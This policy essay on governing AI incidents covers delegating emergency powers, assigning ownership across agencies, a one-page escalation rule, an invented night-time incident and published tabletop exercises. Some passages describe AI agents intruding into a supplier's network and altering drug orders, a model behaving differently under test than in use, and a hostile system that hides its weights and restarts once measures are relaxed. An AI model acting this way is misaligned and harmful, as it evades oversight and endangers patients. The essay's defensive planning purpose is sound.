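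TEPCO later concluded that headquarters had put an outsider's opinion above the judgement of the person responsible. But *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, a May 2011 press report in the Japan Disasters Archive, says such an important decision normally needed the president's approval. If TEPCO is right, Yoshida already had the authority, but a phone call from someone sitting near the Prime Minister made everyone else doubt it.

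People often admire Yoshida for disobeying, and his reasoning was sound, because nobody could promise that pumping would restart once it stopped. It's less clear how much he achieved, since TEPCO later found that some of the water had leaked into other pipes. He also had to deceive his superiors to keep pumping, which left them misinformed, and the company told the public for more than two months that pumping had paused.

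### Standing authority over rockets and power grids

Some decisions always come too fast for staff to consult their superiors, so the people on duty hold the authority permanently. At an American rocket launch, a range-safety officer can destroy the vehicle without asking anyone. Engineers work out in advance how far the rocket can stray before its debris could hit people, and the officer sends the destruct command if it crosses those limits. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and an Air Force officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. Many newer rockets carry an automatic system that does the same job. The officer has little discretion, because the limits are already set and the officer can take only one action.

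Grid operators have a harder job because protecting the system means cutting off customers. A standard from NERC (2015), the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, makes regional coordinators responsible for acting or directing others to act.

On 15 February 2021 a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 am. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, then fell below 59.4. S&P Global (2021) reports that nine minutes below that level would have made more plants disconnect and could have blacked out the whole system. ERCOT cut another 3,000 megawatts immediately and 3,500 more at 1:55 am, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left, according to Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). The frequency recovered, but ERCOT would hardly have had time to wake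 the governor and explain the problem before acting.

ERCOT eventually ordered 20,000 megawatts of power cuts, and more than 4.5 million people lost electricity, according to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). Some had no heating for days and died of cold. A delegated action can be right and still do great harm, so the official who takes it needs to know that the rules support the decision.

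In August 2003 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy made the opposite mistake by not cutting off enough customers to stabilise the grid as its lines failed over more than an hour. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the federal energy regulator, said that cutting 1,500 megawatts would have kept the problem local, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the situation was.

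Investigators recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut power under approved guidelines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on Implementation of Recommendations* warns that fear of retaliation can stop operators from acting in time. Canadian authorities said their laws already gave enough protection against lawsuits, while some American state regulators offered only informal assurances.

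Grid operators also have a good way of passing on orders. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability* describes how a coordinator calculates the total load to cut, divides it among companies by preset percentages, and gets a confirmation from each. By contrast, on September 11 the air defence staff received a general permission to shoot and had to guess how pilots should act on it.

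### The terms of a sound delegation

A government can combine these lessons in a one- or two-page document. The wording below is one possible version for an AI incident, and the time limits would need adjusting.

| Term | Possible wording | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named office and deputies | The head of the national cyber agency, then two deputies in a fixed order | The only authorised person is also out of reach, or several people give conflicting orders |
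| Condition for "unreachable" | Neither the minister nor the minister's deputy has answered after 15 minutes of calls on two separate channels | A cautious official waits for hours, and an impatient one gives up after a single call |
| Closed list of actions | Only the listed measures, and only against systems involved in the incident | The official improvises, and the power grows to fit whatever seems urgent |
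| Automatic expiry | Each measure ends after 12 hours unless the minister ratifies it | A temporary measure continues because nobody has to decide to end it |
| Ratification | The official keeps calling, and the minister must confirm, change or cancel the measure | The minister stays silent and blames the official later, or a useful measure lapses during the attack |
| Record | The time of every call, the evidence, the exact order and who confirmed receiving it | Nobody can establish who approved what, as with Cheney's earlier call to Bush |
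| Legal protection | No lawsuit or dismissal for acting, or declining to act, in good faith within these terms | The official waits for someone else to take the blame |

The definition of "unreachable" is the hardest part of the delegation to write. A minister who has heard the evidence and wants an hour to think is reachable, and an official who disagrees with that choice shouldn't be able to use the delegation to act without the minister's approval. An attacker could also make a minister unreachable, for example by using an AI agent to disable the ministry's phones. The delegation must therefore list only actions the country could tolerate even if somebody had tricked the official into taking them.

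Fukushima also suggests that only the minister or the minister's named deputy should be able to cancel a measure, through a recorded instruction. An adviser who happens to be in the building can pass on the minister's worries but shouldn't be able to order the pumps stopped.

The law should protect officials from personal liability without leaving the victims of a mistake to bear the loss. If an official wrongly takes a hospital's software offline, the government can compensate the hospital. The protection shouldn't cover an official who invents evidence or doesn't try to call the minister.

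The delegation must also be lawful. In 1973 a junior British minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Leaders also can't delegate powers they don't have, so an American president without clear legal power to stop an AI model can't give that power to an official.

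### Which AI decisions to delegate

The power to ask a developer to suspend a model is a good one to delegate in advance. The request needs no legal authority, the developer can refuse it, and the service can restart if the warning was wrong. The official should still ask for the narrowest useful step, such as suspending one group of agents, because a company may treat any government request as an order.

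Isolating the government's own systems is also suitable for advance delegation, as when the Department for Work and Pensions took its services offline in November. Departments should list in advance the systems they can disconnect safely, since disconnecting a benefits website is much less dangerous than disconnecting an ambulance dispatch system. The 48-hour holds that any one of several offices could order don't need advance delegation, because those offices would already have that power themselves.

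Leaders should not delegate the authority to attribute an attack to a foreign state. An accusation can lead to sanctions or retaliation, and withdrawing it may not repair the damage. Delay also does less harm here, because responders can usually contain an attack before they know who is behind it. An official who blamed a hostile government for the Hugging Face attack on the day it became public would have been wrong.

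The head of a cyber agency should not be able to shut down a country's networks, even when political leaders cannot be reached. A shutdown could stop emergency calls and card payments, and it would cut off the engineers trying to fix the problem. Waiting does the most harm when an AI agent is spreading through the whole country, but the government can prepare for that by naming more ministers who may decide if the head of government is unreachable. Voters can hold those ministers responsible, which they can't do with the head of a cyber agency.

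The main AI laws and bills don't appear to delegate power explicitly for when a leader cannot be reached. The closest proposal is probably Grundy and Sadler's crisis plan for Australia, which would settle in advance who can authorise what. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers would go further, because they would intervene automatically and so leave the decision to whoever sets the trigger.

Under general American law, the President can delegate many of his statutory functions in writing to senior officials whom the Senate has confirmed, and the Homeland Security Secretary can delegate most functions within the department. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could probably authorise the director of CISA in advance to order a shutdown. The bill sets no expiry date for these orders, so the Secretary would have to write one into the delegation.

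### Whether delegated power spreads and persists

A critic could reasonably object that officials rarely give emergency powers back. Eisenhower's instructions support this worry, since they began with air defence and grew to cover attacks on American forces overseas. In 1998, almost 40 years after he approved the broader version, unnamed sources said that some elements of advance nuclear authority still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Similarly, an office that can request the suspension of a dangerous AI agent might later use that power against a chatbot that embarrasses the government.

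Expiry and review can reduce this risk, but both the delegation and the measures taken under it have to expire. Eisenhower's instructions limited how long a commander could use the authority after losing contact, but they don't seem to have set an end date for the instructions themselves. A government should therefore limit each measure to 12 hours and the delegation to perhaps a year. The delegation should also lapse when the minister who signed it leaves office, so that every new minister has to read it and decide whether to sign.

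Parliament or an independent reviewer should have to approve each renewal after reading the record of every use, to avoid endless renewals like those of the American opioid emergency. They can do that only if they know the delegation exists. Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would demand restrictions if they learned about the nuclear instructions. For AI, the government could publish the conditions and the list of actions while keeping the phone numbers and officials' names secret.

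Refusing to delegate authority in advance wouldn't necessarily keep it with leaders. On September 11, pilots from Andrews Air Force Base took off with wider authority than Bush or Cheney knew about, because a Secret Service agent and a general had to improvise. With a written delegation, the general would at least have known what his pilots were allowed to do.

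## Naming an owner when an incident crosses agencies and borders

With a written delegation, an official knows what to do when the minister can't be reached. The delegation doesn't help if the official thinks another agency or country is responsible for the incident. These ownership gaps are common in large emergencies and have much the same causes each time.

### Why nobody takes the incident

Each body usually sees only part of the evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that a company trains in one country and runs in a second, with effects in a third. The part visible in each country may look like a routine fault. Officials who see the problem may have no jurisdiction over it, and the incident may develop faster than they can confer.

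Agency mandates add to the confusion. Legislators write them for a sector, such as banking, or for a territory, but one model may serve banks, hospitals and schools in dozens of countries.

Officials also have reasons to hope that somebody else will go first. Whoever suspends a model that hospitals use gets the blame for a false alarm, while every agency that could have acted shares the blame for doing nothing. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose *n* agencies know about an incident and can't consult one another. Acting costs an agency *c*, and each loses *L* if nobody acts. If they all reason alike, each waits with a probability *q* at which acting and waiting are equally costly:

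*c* = *L* × *q*^(*n*−1).

Adding agencies that could deal with an emergency makes it more likely that none of them will. The probability that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If an agency loses a quarter as much by acting as it would if nobody acted, that probability is about 6% with two agencies, 12.5% with three, and about 21% with ten.

Real agencies can phone each other, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they weaken the earlier case for letting either of two offices act, because its calculation assumed an office acts whenever it recognises an emergency.

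### The ash cloud of April 2010

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing ash high into the air, and the wind carried it towards Europe. Ash can stop a jet engine, so international guidance was for pilots to avoid it altogether. Nobody had agreed how much ash an engine could safely take in.

Every country controls its own airspace, so each government decided separately whether to close it. Britain, Ireland and several of their neighbours closed most or all of theirs on 15 April. Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, could monitor the whole network but had no power to open or close airspace. The ash forecasts came from Britain's Met Office, which had no authority over German or French flights.

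EU transport ministers held an emergency videoconference on Monday 19 April, four days after those closures, and agreed on common zones that would apply from the next morning. Flights stayed banned where the ash was thickest. In an intermediate zone, national authorities could allow flights with extra precautions, and elsewhere aircraft could fly normally. By the time traffic recovered, airlines had cancelled about 100,000 flights and lost an estimated $1.7 billion.

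The lack of an owner doesn't explain the whole delay. Ministers could hardly have drawn safe zones on the first day, because engine makers hadn't yet said how much ash their engines could tolerate. British regulators adopted a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre on 20 April. But an office with a duty to resolve the problem might have demanded that number sooner, perhaps years before the eruption.

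In May 2010 the European Commission and Eurocontrol set up a crisis cell to bring governments, airlines and other experts together. A year later another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted, and airlines cancelled only about 900 of some 90,000 planned flights over three days. That eruption was short and its ash fell quickly, so the low number of cancellations can't all be credited to the cell. Each country also still made its own decisions about flights, and those decisions differed. Germany closed several northern airports, while Britain let airlines fly through moderate ash if the regulator had accepted their safety plans.

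### Who was in charge after Hurricane Katrina

Governor Kathleen Blanco and President Bush had both declared emergencies before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Neither the declarations nor the United States' new national response plan settled who was in charge.

On the evening of the 29th, Marty Bahamonde, an official at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, flew over New Orleans and saw that a levee had broken. At about the same time, the Homeland Security operations centre in Washington was reporting that the levees seemed to have held. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff didn't designate the storm an "incident of national significance" until the following evening. The designation was meant to bring the federal response together.

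Federal and state leaders then argued over who should command the soldiers. Blanco commanded the Louisiana National Guard and Bush commanded the regular forces. Late on 2 September the White House proposed putting both forces under one general, who would answer to Bush and Blanco. Blanco refused, and on 3 September Bush sent regular troops under a separate command. By then thousands of people had spent days in the city's convention centre without enough food or water. More than 1,300 people died in the disaster, though many drowned before an agreement on command could have helped.

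Congress reorganised FEMA in 2006 and let it send help before a state asked. A later law made it normal for one *dual-status commander* to lead both state and federal troops, answering to the governor for the state troops and to the president for the federal ones. This worked fairly well after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when governors and the Pentagon quickly agreed on commanders, although some Marines landed on Staten Island outside the local commander's control. The reforms were not enough when Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, because FEMA had too few supplies on the island despite its clearer authority.

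### No agreed threshold for loss of control

Officials facing a runaway AI system lack even an agreed list of warning signs, whereas aviation regulators needed one number from the engine makers. Somani and colleagues' 2025 RAND report covers *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no clear thresholds for when this should trigger an emergency response and no consensus on which abilities could lead to it. They also found that companies' safety frameworks handle escalation inconsistently. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, but a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

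RAND wants governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has no severity scores yet, so an official could use its definition of a "control incident" to decide that something had gone wrong, but not whether it was an emergency.

### Eight questions and an unnamed caller

Gomez and colleagues offer a more practical test of whether an incident needs an international response. It applies eight criteria in sequence and ends in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The table applies the test to the Medicare breach as of 10 September, when OpenAI told the Australian government about it. The answers are judgements based on public accounts.

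| Criterion | What follows | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | If not, discard; if unclear, keep it and investigate | Yes |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | The paper excludes no sector, not even defence | Yes |
| 3. Did a model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a dangerous model's weights escape, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | If any is true, escalate at once | Probably not by September |
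| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | If so, add up the harm from all of them | Possibly, with the Hugging Face attack |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised kind become severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate | No sign of it |
| 6. Does stopping the spread, or warning others, need several countries? | If so, escalate | Arguable |
| 7. Will permanent harm in one country affect others? | If so, escalate | No sign of it |
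| 8. Does a near miss reveal a danger elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard | Yes |

The result is at least an alert. It could have been stronger in June, because OpenAI didn't know its agent was in the portal and could hardly have confirmed that it was able to stop the agent. Under the third criterion, anyone who had spotted the agent then would have had good grounds to escalate immediately.

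The fourth criterion links incidents that occur within about 30 days of each other if they have the same technical cause, 60 if they involve similar ways of using AI, and 90 if different models behave similarly. The Hugging Face attack began 23 days after the Medicare breach, so even the shortest window would link them if they had the same technical cause, but public accounts don't establish that they did.

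Under the paper's method, assessors of permanent harm should start from the worst case that fits the early evidence. They score, from 0 to 1, how much can't be recovered at each of four stages: stopping the process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and repairing the damage to society. They start high because an official who downgrades an incident too early may permanently lose options.

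The sequence starts when someone detects an incident, but it doesn't specify who must then work through the questions, because the paper deliberately leaves out institutional responsibilities. An Australian official who reached "alert" on 10 September would still have had to work out whom to phone. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI was best placed to answer the third question and the Australian government the fifth. Matching incidents across several developers would require what the paper calls a central coordinating body, which it doesn't name.

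The paper also treats a country's inability to make a foreign developer fix a problem as grounds only for an alert. That seems too mild if the developer's AI agent is still inside a government network.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They had discussed the idea since 2023, when Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Shared alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea in spring 2026.

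The September agreement includes little detail about how the channel would work. In a fact sheet, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another exchange on AI by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) is similar. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

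Officials had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November. Bessent leads the American side and created the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are economic officials, and the first session took place within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

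Both men can reach their leaders quickly, but neither is known to run incident response. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese port's network on a Saturday night. The company might tell CAISI, CISA or the Super Intelligence Force. There is no published rule for which of them should tell the Treasury, or for whether the Treasury should then call Beijing.

China has a similar problem. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that several agencies share oversight of AI, while many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments first need to make major companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire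 dedicated technical staff.

The caller may also not know whether to report an accident or an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but an agent inside a port could look the same in either case. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

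It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News said the United States and China had confirmed the formal dialogue for 27 November, but by early December neither government seemed to have announced that it had happened. The dialogue was separate from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

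Keeping the emergency line inside the trade talks is risky because the line needs to keep working even if either side walks out. The trade truce has a deadline in January, and in November Beijing threatened countermeasures against new American export curbs.

### Four ways to assign an owner

A *default owner* is the office responsible for an incident until another office accepts it. In maritime rescue, for example, the first rescue centre to hear a distress call has to coordinate the response until the centre responsible for that area takes over, even if the ship is sinking off another country's coast.

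For AI incidents, the default owner could be the national cyber agency, which is likely to have staff on duty at night. It would record the report, ask the developer to preserve its records, warn likely victims and find the department that should lead. None of this requires new legal powers. The agency should stay responsible until that department accepts the incident in writing, so that it can't hand over the incident with an email nobody reads. With a default owner, whoever opened OpenAI's message to the Australian government would at least have known where to send it.

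The default owner could easily get stuck with incidents that no other office wants. Governments can prevent this by giving other offices a *duty to accept or refuse* an incident within a set time, perhaps two hours. An office that refuses should have to give a reason and suggest who is better placed. If an office doesn't reply, the incident should stay with the default owner while a named senior official decides who should own it.

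A handoff can fail even after the new owner accepts it. On 11 October 2013, people on a sinking boat near the Italian island of Lampedusa phoned Italy's rescue centre. The boat was in Malta's rescue zone, so Malta took over, but an Italian navy ship was much closer and Italian officials were slow to send it. More than 200 people died. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Italy had failed to protect their right to life. An office that hands over an AI incident should likewise keep doing whatever only it can do, such as reading the developer's logs.

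A *standing coordinator* would watch for incidents that nobody has claimed and assign them. It needs the power to do this, because otherwise it could know about an incident and still wait for another office to act. It could also collect reports from many companies and identify incidents that share a cause. Chatham House suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence.

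Governments could instead create a *treaty body*. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they agreed a convention on early notification within five months. It requires a country to warn any other country its radiation might affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chatham House recommends drafting AI agreements before a crisis, and notes that a draft amendment on refrigerant gases was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. The prospects for an AI treaty are poorer. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A narrower duty to notify might be easier to agree, but each government would still need an office to receive the warnings.

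A government should start by naming a default owner and setting a reply deadline, because it can do both without waiting for any other country. It can appoint the coordinator next, since officials will soon find cases that two departments both refuse to take.

### When the developer is abroad

Naming an agency as the owner doesn't give it power over a foreign company. Australian officials could have taken the Medicare portal offline and searched its logs, but they would have struggled to make OpenAI hand over records or stop agents running in the United States. An agency that expects to take the blame for things it can't control will also resist becoming the default owner.

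The law could reduce that resistance by judging the owner only on what it can do. The owner can isolate its own country's systems, warn other victims, and send the developer a written request for help with a deadline. It can also pass the request to the developer's government, if somebody there has a duty to answer. In the United States, CAISI would probably understand such a request best but has no clear power to enforce it.

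Governments could require any company selling AI services in their country to provide a contact who answers at any hour, and to preserve records on request. A large market like the EU could probably insist on this, but a small country has less leverage. The rule also wouldn't cover a developer that sells nothing in the country, or an unknown person running a model whose weights are public.

A default owner may also misread the incident. A cyber agency that receives a warning about a chatbot and a pathogen might spend the first day looking for a break-in. The health department should therefore be able to claim the case without waiting for the cyber agency to offer it. Other agencies might stop paying attention once they know someone else is responsible, so they need to keep their own duty to pass on what they see.

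If neither the company nor its government replies, the owner can only protect systems in its own country. It should start doing that as soon as it sends the request.

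## Writing the escalation rule and rehearsing it

A duty officer who gets a call about an AI agent at two in the morning needs one page setting out who does what, by when, and what happens if they don't. The officer won't have time to read a delegation, a voting rule and a list of responsible departments.

### The rule on one page

This version suits a country with a testing institute, a national cyber agency and a minister responsible for AI incidents. The cyber agency owns each incident until another office accepts it.

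| Act | Who holds the right | Deputy | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Developer's head of security | Engineer on call | One hour from first suspicion | Any employee may call the duty line, and the developer risks a fine |
| Assess | Testing institute's duty team | Cyber agency's analysts | First page one hour after the notice, then every six hours | The minister gets whatever exists, marked unfinished |
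| Recommend | Three experts on duty | Next three on the roster | Four hours after the first assessment | The minister decides without them, and the public record says so |
| Declare | Minister | Deputy minister, then head of government | Two hours after the recommendation | The decision passes to the next person |
| Order measures | Minister | Deputy minister; if neither is reachable, the cyber agency's duty officer, for a hold of up to six hours | 30 minutes after the assessment | A duty officer's hold lapses after six hours unless the minister ratifies it |
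| Stand down | Minister, after a written report from the institute | Independent reviewer | Seven days after a declaration | The emergency ends unless a parliamentary committee extends it |

Names and phone numbers go on the back. The six-hour hold is shorter than those suggested earlier for agency heads because a duty officer may be quite junior.

The last column needs the most care. An assessment that isn't finished on time goes to the minister as it is, and a decision that isn't made on time passes to someone else, but silence never counts as agreement to a bigger measure.

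The wording of any threshold also matters, because officials may struggle to apply legal definitions under time pressure, as Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* One EU test asks whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which few duty officers could determine in the middle of the night. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. One could be whether an agent is active in a network it has no permission to enter.

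### An invented Saturday night

In this invented incident, a developer is running 300 agents in an overnight test, and the same model also serves 2,000 paying customers. At 02:10 on a Saturday, an engineer sees signs that some of the company's agents are inside the network of a firm in a neighbouring country, and is 60% sure that they are. The firm supplies medicines to 30 hospitals.

| Time | Act | What happens |
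|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | | The engineer pauses the test without asking anyone, but can't see the supplier's network and so can't tell whether this has worked |
| 02:35 | Notify | The developer phones the cyber agency's duty line and leaves the cause open |
| 02:40 | | The duty officer takes ownership and tells the developer to keep its logs |
| 02:45 | | The duty officer starts calling the minister and the deputy minister on two channels |
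| 02:50 | | The duty officer warns the neighbouring country's cyber agency, which phones the supplier |
| 03:00 | | Neither minister has answered, so the rule treats them as unreachable |
| 03:20 | Assess | The institute sends its first page |
| 03:25 | Order measures | The duty officer cuts the internet access of the customers' agents for six hours; the developer objects but complies |
| 04:15 | | The minister's plane lands and she answers, 90 minutes after the first call |
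| 04:30 | Ratify | She confirms the hold but exempts agents that a pharmacy chain uses to check prescriptions |
| 05:30 | | The supplier's logs arrive and show that the activity stopped when the engineer paused the test |
| 07:00 | Recommend | The experts advise against declaring an emergency |
| 07:40 | Declare | The minister agrees with them and declares nothing |
| 08:30 | Stand down | The institute reports no sign of copies elsewhere, and the minister ends the hold |

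The duty officer needed the chance that a hold on the customers' agents would stop anything, which was lower than the 60% chance that the intruders belonged to the developer. The engineer had already paused the test, so the hold would help only if some of the customers' agents were involved too. The institute put the chance of that at one half if the intruders were the developer's. The hold therefore had a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of stopping anything.

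Suppose the minister had told duty officers in advance to order a hold whenever this chance was at least 25%. By the earlier formula, *p* > *C*/*L*, that threshold implies she considered leaving a real intruder active about four times as bad as a needless hold. At 30%, the duty officer was right to act, but the chance was only slightly above the threshold.

The hold turned out to be unnecessary. Customers lost up to five hours of work, and some would reasonably want compensation. The 02:50 phone call did far more good. The agents had changed the quantities in some drug orders before the pause, and the call gave the supplier about three hours to find the errors before its vans left at 06:00.

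If the minister had remained unreachable, the hold would have lapsed at 09:25. By then the supplier's logs had made it safe to reconnect the agents. Without those logs, the lapse would have been risky, so the rule should list enough deputies that a hold is unlikely to lapse because nobody can be reached.

### The same night without a rule

Now suppose no rule exists. The engineer still pauses the test at 02:10, but the company's managers and lawyers want to be more certain before they tell anyone. At 11:30 one of them phones an acquaintance at the testing institute. The institute thinks the cyber agency should handle it, the cyber agency suggests the health department, and the health department points out that the hospitals are abroad. At 15:30 the cyber agency agrees to take the case. The minister answers her phone immediately, but her lawyers need time to find a power she can use.

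| Stage | With the rule | Without it | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From discovery to notice | 25 minutes | 9 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| From notice to an owner | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| From an owner to the warning abroad | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| From an owner to the order | 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The supplier gets its warning 13 hours later, at 15:50, when the wrong doses may already be in the hospitals. The order comes 14 hours and 35 minutes later, at 18:00.

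Nearly all of this delay comes from the company's hesitation and the argument over who owns the incident. The minister's absence causes none of it, because nobody tries to call her until long after she has landed. Even in the first version, the duty officer's delegated power saved only about an hour.

The times are invented, so they can't prove how much time a rule would save, but OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach looks similar. A government with little time to prepare should probably set up the duty line and name the owner before it drafts a delegation.

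### Who may end the emergency

In the invented incident, the minister did not declare an emergency, so there was only a short hold to end. Deciding when to end a declared emergency is harder, and officials can stand down too early or too late.

An office that has gained extra powers has reasons to keep them. Its officials also know that people will blame them if the danger returns soon after they give those powers up. This can lead to years of renewals, as it did with the American opioid emergency.

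A minister may also want to end the response too soon, perhaps to announce a success or to stop businesses complaining. That is dangerous if the agent is only dormant. Gruetzemacher describes a hostile system that hides its weights across consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and restart the system when it finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their measures.

The rule therefore needs a separate check against each mistake. The minister can end an emergency early, but only after the testing institute has reported in writing on whether the threat is gone. Only a parliamentary committee can extend it. An independent reviewer should also be able to end it if the minister won't. The reviewer would also need the institute's report first, and shouldn't work for anyone who used the emergency powers.

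The institute can never prove that no copy survives. It should say where it looked, what it couldn't search and how likely it thinks it is that a copy survives. The minister then has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

Automatic expiry conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to maintain each measure against a hostile system until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Expiry could reconnect an agent that nobody has removed, and the agent could wait for the end date if it were published. But if nobody can verify that the threat is gone, the measures could last forever. It is probably best to treat the government's special powers and the suspect machines separately. The powers should expire on a fixed date. Owners can keep the machines offline for longer, and a court could order this if an owner refused.

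Systems also shouldn't all restart at once. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting them in a "safe mode" for diagnostics. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to check first that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, The Vanguard USA reports. These checks are useful, but developers carry them out on their own systems, so the institute should observe them after a declared emergency.

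Someone should also investigate the incident afterward. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory role. Such a board could judge the government's decisions as well as the developer's if it could get both their records.

### What other plans would add

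Gruetzemacher's plan is for much worse incidents than the invented one. He sorts containment into three classes:

- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 shuts down infrastructure such as electricity across a wide area.

Each step up requires approval from a higher level of government, but he doesn't name the offices or set time limits. The one-page rule could do both for Class 0. The other two classes need the extra approvals that any irreversible measure should require.

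He also proposes that the damage needed to justify each class should roughly match the damage the class itself would do. That is a sensible starting point when officials are sure of the facts, but the formula behind the duty officer's hold sets a higher threshold when they are unsure.

His defaults differ from the rule's. If somebody tampers with an automatic circuit-breaker, he wants it to disconnect the system, which makes sense for a machine that can reset quickly. But he also says a protocol might default to Class 2 if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. He would require extremely high confidence before anyone chose Class 2 deliberately, so it is odd to let broken communications trigger it. With this default, an attacker could make a country switch off its own power by cutting the right phone lines.

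A government could instead organise its plan around the first 72 hours. On the first day, the developer would preserve the evidence and write a preliminary report that separates what its staff saw from what they think it means. Outside experts would then check the report, and officials would decide what to do. By the third day, the government would need to make a public statement, because employees and customers would already be talking about the incident.

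This arrangement handles evidence well. The developer would rank the competing explanations in its report and state how confident its staff are in each, and officials would have to keep those doubts in every later version. Different audiences would also get different details, so the public would learn that an investigation is under way, but only the people fixing the flaw would learn how to exploit it. But with only three broad phases to go by, a duty officer wouldn't know when to stop waiting. If officials waited for the outside experts' report before warning victims, the supplier's vans would have left long before the warning. A government could use this approach for its records and public statements and keep the one-page rule for decisions.

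### What the published exercises found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

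In the scenario, the government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The one-page rule doesn't cover this yet. It should require a minister whose department has funded the developer to hand the decision to a named minister from another department.

The players found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than either a broad public warning or silence, which supports phoning the supplier first.

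RAND ran a harder scenario four times in the United States in 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players advised the president after a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help to contain it, and a government could hardly do both.

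The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A duty officer's powers should consist of measures like these, because the officer will often have to act before anyone knows who is responsible. The players also wanted a response plan written before the crisis and ways to shut down particular systems without affecting everything else. In one run, they also wanted communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise.

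These exercises are better evidence of what officials want than of how they would perform. Smith and colleagues recorded what the players discussed, not how long they took to reach a decision. Only seven of the 50 players were current or former senior principals, and nine of the 12 in one run were junior analysts. The players were already in the room when the crisis began, so the exercises did not test gathering them, which is one of the hardest parts of a real crisis.

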